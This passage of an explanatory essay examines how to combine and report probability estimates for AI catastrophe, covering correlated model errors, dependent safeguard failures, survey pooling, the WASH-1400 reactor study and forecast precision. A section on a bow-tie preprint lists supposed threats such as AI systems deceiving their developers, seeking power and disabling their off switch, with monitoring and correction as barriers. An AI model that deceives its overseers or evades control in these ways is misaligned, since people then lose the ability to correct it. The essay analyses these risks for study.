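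Models from different companies still made correlated errors, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. Human panels were worth about twice as many independent judges as the model panel. Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel also fell short on the chatbot replies, where the correct answers did not depend on a vote among raters.

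*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a legal benchmark, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Copies of a single model share even more of their errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between answers from six different models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, the 50 simulated experts that Barrett and colleagues ran on one model would be equivalent to 1.2 independent experts. Their roles and questions were different, so the real figure may be higher, but the number of simulated experts is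 a poor guide to it.

Letting the models read one another's answers could make the problem worse. The mathematical model in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) implies that, among outside sources that are wrong equally often, the most misleading is the one whose errors match those the receiving model already tends to make. A Delphi round among similar models can therefore strengthen a shared mistake that it is meant to correct.

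### What the remedies ask of the judges

The most direct remedy is to ask conditional questions. For the two filters, a judge estimates how often the second fails on attacks that have beaten the first. For a series of reports, the judge gives each likelihood ratio in light of the earlier reports. The judge then has to remember those reports as well as imagine the condition, which makes it harder to hide the running total from the judge.

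An analyst can also add the common cause to a Bayesian network as a separate variable. The judges estimate how likely the cause is, and how likely each part is to fail with and without it. For ten yes-or-no events, that takes 21 probabilities, compared with 1,023 to cover every combination of the events. This works well when people can name the cause, such as a language model that both filters use. The network still treats the events as independent once the presence or absence of that cause is known, so it leaves out any second shared weakness that nobody thought of.

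When the cause of the dependence is unknown, an analyst can still represent it with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. In the Gaussian copula, each filter's hidden score for an attack is drawn from a bell curve, and the filter fails if the score falls in the lowest 1 percent. The analyst chooses how strongly the two filters' scores are correlated. The probability that both filters fail is 0.034 percent at a correlation of 0.2, 0.13 percent at 0.5, and 0.38 percent at 0.8.

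Judges assessing ten events would have to estimate 45 pairwise correlations as well as the ten probabilities. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports that people's estimates varied less when they stated correlations directly than when researchers derived them from other answers. The estimates improved with training and with averaging across several methods. But if a judge can't tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.8, the joint failure probability remains uncertain by a factor of 11.

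#### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Even correct correlations for every pair of parts don't determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent safeguards would. At least two patterns of failure fit these rates, and testing the safeguards in pairs can't distinguish them. In the first, every attack beats either none of the safeguards or exactly two, with all four outcomes equally likely, so the three never all fail together. In the second, every attack beats either exactly one safeguard or all three, again with equal likelihood, so all three fail together a quarter of the time.

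Chen found a gap of this kind in real data. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A Gaussian copula fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent, and a Clayton copula, which makes extreme joint failures more common, predicted 2.6 percent. Chen attributes the gap to problems that make every model fail at once, like the shared cause in the beta-factor model.

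Seventeen problems are a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, lies above both predictions. The result also depends on question format. At least one model was right on every question when Chen used multiple-choice science questions, but all of the models failed on 10 of 79 questions when they had to answer without options. Dependence measured in one kind of test may therefore be a poor guide to dependence in another, and an even poorer guide to dependence in a catastrophe.

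#### When to use a bound instead

Bounds on a joint probability can be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. For the two filters, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 1 percent. If the judges also agree that the failure of one filter never makes the other less likely to fail, the lower bound rises to 0.01 percent, the figure for independent filters. If Carlsmith's figures are read as unconditional, the same kind of judgment would narrow the range for their joint probability from 0–40 percent to 5.1–40 percent. The judges need to agree only on the direction of the dependence.

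Bounds are much less useful for combining evidence. Suppose two reports each have a probability of 0.4 if a model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If nothing is known about their dependence, the two reports might never occur together when the model is dangerous, or never when it is safe. Their combined ratio could therefore be anything from zero upward, so the assessor has to find out where the reports came from.

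A badly estimated dependence can be worse than a bound when a decision depends on the estimate. Suppose a regulator allows the two filters a joint failure probability of at most 0.05 percent. An analyst who guesses a correlation of 0.2 gets 0.034 percent and approves the system, but if the correlation is really 0.5, the joint failure probability is more than twice the limit. Given the range from 0 to 1 percent instead, the regulator would have seen that the approval rested on a guess and that the company should first test the filters against the same attacks. If the limit were 2 percent, the regulator could approve the system from the upper bound alone, without an estimate of the correlation.

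## How much precision the combined number deserves

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to exactly 5.1376 percent. When he tried low and high figures instead, the product ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, so most of those digits are meaningless. How precisely to state such a number depends on what errors it could contain.

The component judgments may be wrong (input uncertainty). The formula may combine them incorrectly, for example by treating two filters as independent when they share a weakness (structural uncertainty). The model may also leave out a route to disaster, or something that would prevent one (omission uncertainty).

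Monte Carlo sampling usually covers only uncertainty in the inputs. In the invented three-step example, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 gives a 1 percent risk. If each figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a natural log scale, a factor of about 1.35, a simulation gives a 90 percent range of about 0.4 to 2.4 percent. But if the analyst has overlooked a separate route with a 5 percent chance of causing disaster, the total risk is about 6 percent, far outside that range. Running 100,000 passes instead of 1,000 would only estimate the ends of the range more precisely.

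A simulation can include structural uncertainty if the analyst assigns weights to several rival structures, but nobody can weight a structure they haven't thought of. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of existential risk from AI, which treat humanity's protection as a series of layers. Someone with no information about the layers might treat each as equally likely to hold or fail. Grossi argues that the relations between the layers make disaster more likely than this approach first suggests. Widening the ranges for individual layers would not correct such a mistake.

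### Why the median falls below the mean

Replacing single figures with distributions can make a risk look much smaller if the result is judged by its median. Suppose each of six steps towards a catastrophe is equally likely to have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the other steps. The mean for each step is 0.6, so the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. But the median product, with three low values and three high ones, is 0.3³ × 0.9³, or 2.0 percent. A few combinations with mostly high values pull the mean above the median.

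A health economist applied this idea to AI in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay won a third prize, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a model based on Carlsmith's. Pooling the answers to each step and multiplying the results gave an 18.7 percent chance that an out-of-control AI will cause a catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence.

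The economist then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65 percent, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent. The essay used 1.6 percent as its headline figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

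The method comes from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations, a question it suits better than AI risk. If a coin toss decides between 10 billion civilisations and none, the mean is 5 billion, but there is still a 50 percent chance of seeing none. By contrast, if a coin toss decides between a 2 percent and a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, 16 percent. Several commenters made this objection, and it seems right for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. The economist replied that the full distribution matters more than any average, because people should prepare differently for a low-risk and a high-risk world.

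That reply requires the distribution to describe possible worlds, but the survey measured disagreement between people. Someone who answers 50 percent may think the outcome is a matter of chance, or may be unsure whether the probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. The survey answers don't distinguish these cases, so they don't show that half of all possible worlds are safe.

Mixing answers from different people also distorts the result, much as pooling each component before multiplying can. Suppose one expert gives all six steps 10 percent and another gives them all 90 percent. Multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging the two products gives 27 percent. If a computer instead picks one of the two experts' answers at random for each step, the average product falls to 1.6 percent.

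The effect in the real survey was smaller but still large. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question had an even larger effect on the headline figure, raising the geometric mean of odds to about 7 percent.

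In a later essay, the economist kept the survey but changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's chain does not represent the order in which other events might happen. In the new model, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a complete solution to AI alignment can happen, and only the first one counts. The estimated risk fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The earlier model's ranges could not have revealed this difference because that model did not include timing.

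### A 90 percent range of three percentage points

A preprint from June 2026 gives the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 as 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. There are six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then adds the six results. For deception, the most likely values give

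0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

The three barriers here are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment methods that still work on more capable systems.

Each input has a triangular distribution with a low, a most likely and a high value. The overall range is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so overestimates of some inputs cancel underestimates of others. But an author who is too optimistic about one barrier may be too optimistic about all of them. The formula gives 4.3 percent with every input at its low value and 30 percent with every input at its high value. Even the preprint's sensitivity analysis, which raises or lowers only the threats' starting probabilities, all together, gives 8.2 to 17.9 percent.

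The inputs are also doubtful. The preprint took them from earlier literature, and its appendix often notes that a range was inferred for lack of a direct source. For example, it cites Carlsmith's 40 percent for alignment difficulty to support a 45 percent chance that an alignment method fails, although these are probabilities of different things. The preprint notes that its result agrees with existing expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because it drew on many of those estimates to choose its inputs.

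The range also leaves out structural uncertainty. The calculation is based on the assumptions that barriers fail independently and that threats almost never overlap. But a deceptive system might also seek power and disable its off switch, and adding the threats would then count one loss of control several times. If barriers share a weakness, the estimate would instead be too low. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk, but describes its narrow range as a sign of robustness.

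Another of the preprint's results seems to contain a mistake. The preprint gives the expected severity of a loss of control as 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and concludes that the barriers would limit the damage if control were lost. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 percent probability of losing control. Without that factor, the published inputs add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the model adds six consequences that can happen together. The reported range of 1.75 to 1.96 does not reflect this problem.

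### The chance that the argument is wrong

No calculation fully includes the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. A report that calls the risk one in a million is giving P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. The law of total probability then gives the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby also use for safety cases:

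P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in that case. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had said one in a billion instead, the answer would be almost the same.

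Correcting for the chance that the argument fails has little effect on moderate estimates unless the risk is very different in that case, but it can greatly change very small ones. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about one in five million. A 1 percent chance that the argument misses something, with a 1 percent risk in that case, would raise this about 500-fold. Very high estimates would fall for the same reason.

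To estimate how often arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the share with serious flaws. Ord and colleagues also distinguish between errors in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, had an error in their model. They understood the physics but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

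Long arguments offer more chances for error. An analysis of a particle collider in the United States put the risk that the collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a gap. The safety argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Their corrected analysis still found a very low risk.

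#### Where the second risk figure could come from

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues say few people would dispute that we know very little about it for colliders. One reasonable approach is to use what someone would believe without the argument, because the estimate should return to that level if a flaw makes the argument worthless. This could be an expert's direct judgment, made before seeing the model, or the rate for a broad class of similar events.

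Many flaws in an argument make its result only somewhat inaccurate. Suppose nine in ten flaws mean that the true risk is ten times the reported one in a million, and one in ten makes the argument worthless, leaving a 1 percent risk. The average risk given a flaw is then about 0.1 percent. If the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, the overall risk is about 1 in 90,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if every flaw made the argument worthless. An analyst therefore has to say what counts as a flaw before estimating the chance of one or the risk given one.

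A separate argument can also supply the figure. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gives three arguments. The first is that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they would probably stay electrically charged, so natural collisions would have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. The third is that even stable, neutral black holes would be harmless, based on the survival of dense stars. Each additional argument lowers the risk that remains if the previous ones fail, as long as they don't share a mistake.

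Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their argument might be wrong. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Someone who thinks the method has only a 10 percent chance of being right should arrive at about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the original figure. The correction is hard to avoid, but it is only as precise as the two numbers it depends on, and both are rough guesses.

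### The reactor study of 1975

The best-known dispute about the precision of a combined risk estimate concerns nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the risk from American commercial reactors. It used event trees, which start with a problem such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. It estimated each system's probability of failure with fault trees, which trace the failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. The study put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

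The commission presented the results with great confidence, saying in its press release that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. After a member of Congress complained, the commission appointed a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study could have understated the risk because it handled common-cause failures inadequately, or overstated it because it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident and often used cautious inputs. They were confident, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated",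 which they blamed on sparse data, poor statistics and the failure to quantify common causes.

Lewis said in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, and was sure only that it had understated the uncertainty.

The nuclear industry's supporters disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, though it could be too low by a factor of less than 4. But it also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis's main criticism.

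Lewis and colleagues added that nobody can prove that a set of event trees and fault trees is complete, and that analysts can only try to show that what they left out is small. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than experience alone can show. For example, 500 reactor-years without a core melt would rule out rates above about 1 in 170 per reactor-year with 95 percent confidence. The study's figure is about 120 times lower, and that difference depends entirely on the model.

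In January 1979, the commission accepted the review's findings. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), enclosed in letters to Congress, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still let its staff use the probabilities to compare designs, with the review's criticisms in mind, but not as the main basis for a decision.

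#### What Three Mile Island vindicated

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, because the study had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important contributors to the risk. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had criticised the commission for giving these dangers too little attention in its research and regulation.

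The accident did not support the study's overall probability. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 500 reactor-years is 2.5 percent, compared with 22 percent at a rate of 1 in 2,000. If the partial melting counts as a core melt, the accident is about nine times as likely under the higher rate, which is evidence that the study's figure was too low. But this is a single accident, and it could have happened by chance even if the study's figure was right.

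The accident also doesn't show how wide the error bounds should have been. A fault tree can rank failures correctly even if its estimates of how often they happen are wrong, because an error that affects every sequence equally leaves their order unchanged. This is a reason to trust rankings more than totals, but an error in one branch, such as an overlooked common cause, can change the ranking too.

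The method is still in use. NUREG-1150, a later study of five plants, updated and extended the 1975 work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgment. People who build AI risk models can copy the trees more easily than the data, because the data come from decades of records on pumps and valves.

### The case for giving a number anyway

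Even when a number's final digits are unreliable, replacing it with words can make a forecast less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) by rounding 888,328 forecasts of political events from a tournament to match common verbal scales, including expressions recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most.

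If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the forecast adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding them to the middle of seven equal categories worsens the average score by about 0.0017. If differences within a category were only noise, rounding would do no harm on average. The accuracy the forecasters lost through rounding therefore shows that their finer distinctions contained information.

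Nobody can run this test on estimates of AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to score. The forecasters in the tournament also answered many questions and learned how they had done. Their results are a good reason to use numbers for components that will resolve, such as whether someone will publish a way past a model's safeguards within six months. The results don't show that the difference between 5.1 and 5.4 percent is meaningful in an estimate of catastrophe by 2070.

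A rough number can be more useful than a word. "Very unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 100,000, and those risks justify very different precautions. Wisakanto and colleagues' coarse bands would distinguish these risks without implying that the estimate is accurate to two significant digits.

People also disagree about whether governments should use such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state needs a justification its citizens can accept before it imposes costly restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. The essay questions whether any of the estimates cited in policy debates has such a justification, though it accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar worry by pointing out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise,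 disputed probabilities based on expert judgment. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing carries risks too.

Both arguments have merit. A government that declines to restrict open models is still making a decision, and it has to make that decision even if nobody states a probability. But this doesn't justify building a rule around a figure as precise as 12.8 percent. Officials need to know which decisions would change if the probability were 30 percent instead of 4 percent.

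### Four ways to report the result

The table shows how an analyst could report the three-step example, where the figures of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a 1 percent risk.

| Form | What the analyst reports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval from a simulation | 1 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.4 to 2.4 percent | Covers only the inputs |
| Imprecise probability | 0 to 10 percent, if the figures are unconditional and nothing is known about dependence | May be too wide to settle a decision |
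| Sensitivity table | 0.5 percent if safeguards fail with probability 0.1, and 2 percent if they fail with probability 0.4 | Can miss errors that occur together |
| Rival structures | 1 percent with one route to disaster, and 1.45 percent with two more | Covers only structures that someone has thought of |

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, often a range, that an analyst gives because the evidence doesn't justify choosing one. The Fréchet bounds are a simple example. An imprecise probability looks like an interval from a simulation, but unlike that interval, it doesn't imply that some values in the range are more likely than others.

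Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $100 million loss and only the expected cost matters, the precaution is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 percent. A range of 2 to 10 percent is narrow enough for this decision because all of it is above 1 percent. With a range of 0 to 10 percent, the decision-maker has to find more evidence or adopt a further rule, such as preparing for the worst value in the range.

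Sensitivity tables are more useful when they also change related inputs together. In the bow-tie preprint, the estimate stays between 11.5 and 14.1 percent when the alignment methods are made better or worse, but it moves much more when all the threat probabilities change together. Neither test shows what would happen if the threats and barriers were all worse than expected.

Building rival structures takes more work than varying the inputs to one, but it can reveal differences that no range of inputs would show. For example, confidence in the same safety claim varied from 55 to 99.7 percent depending on the combining rule. When results differ that much, averaging them would hide the difference, which is the most important finding. The analyst should report each result with the assumption that produces it, so readers can see which assumption to investigate.
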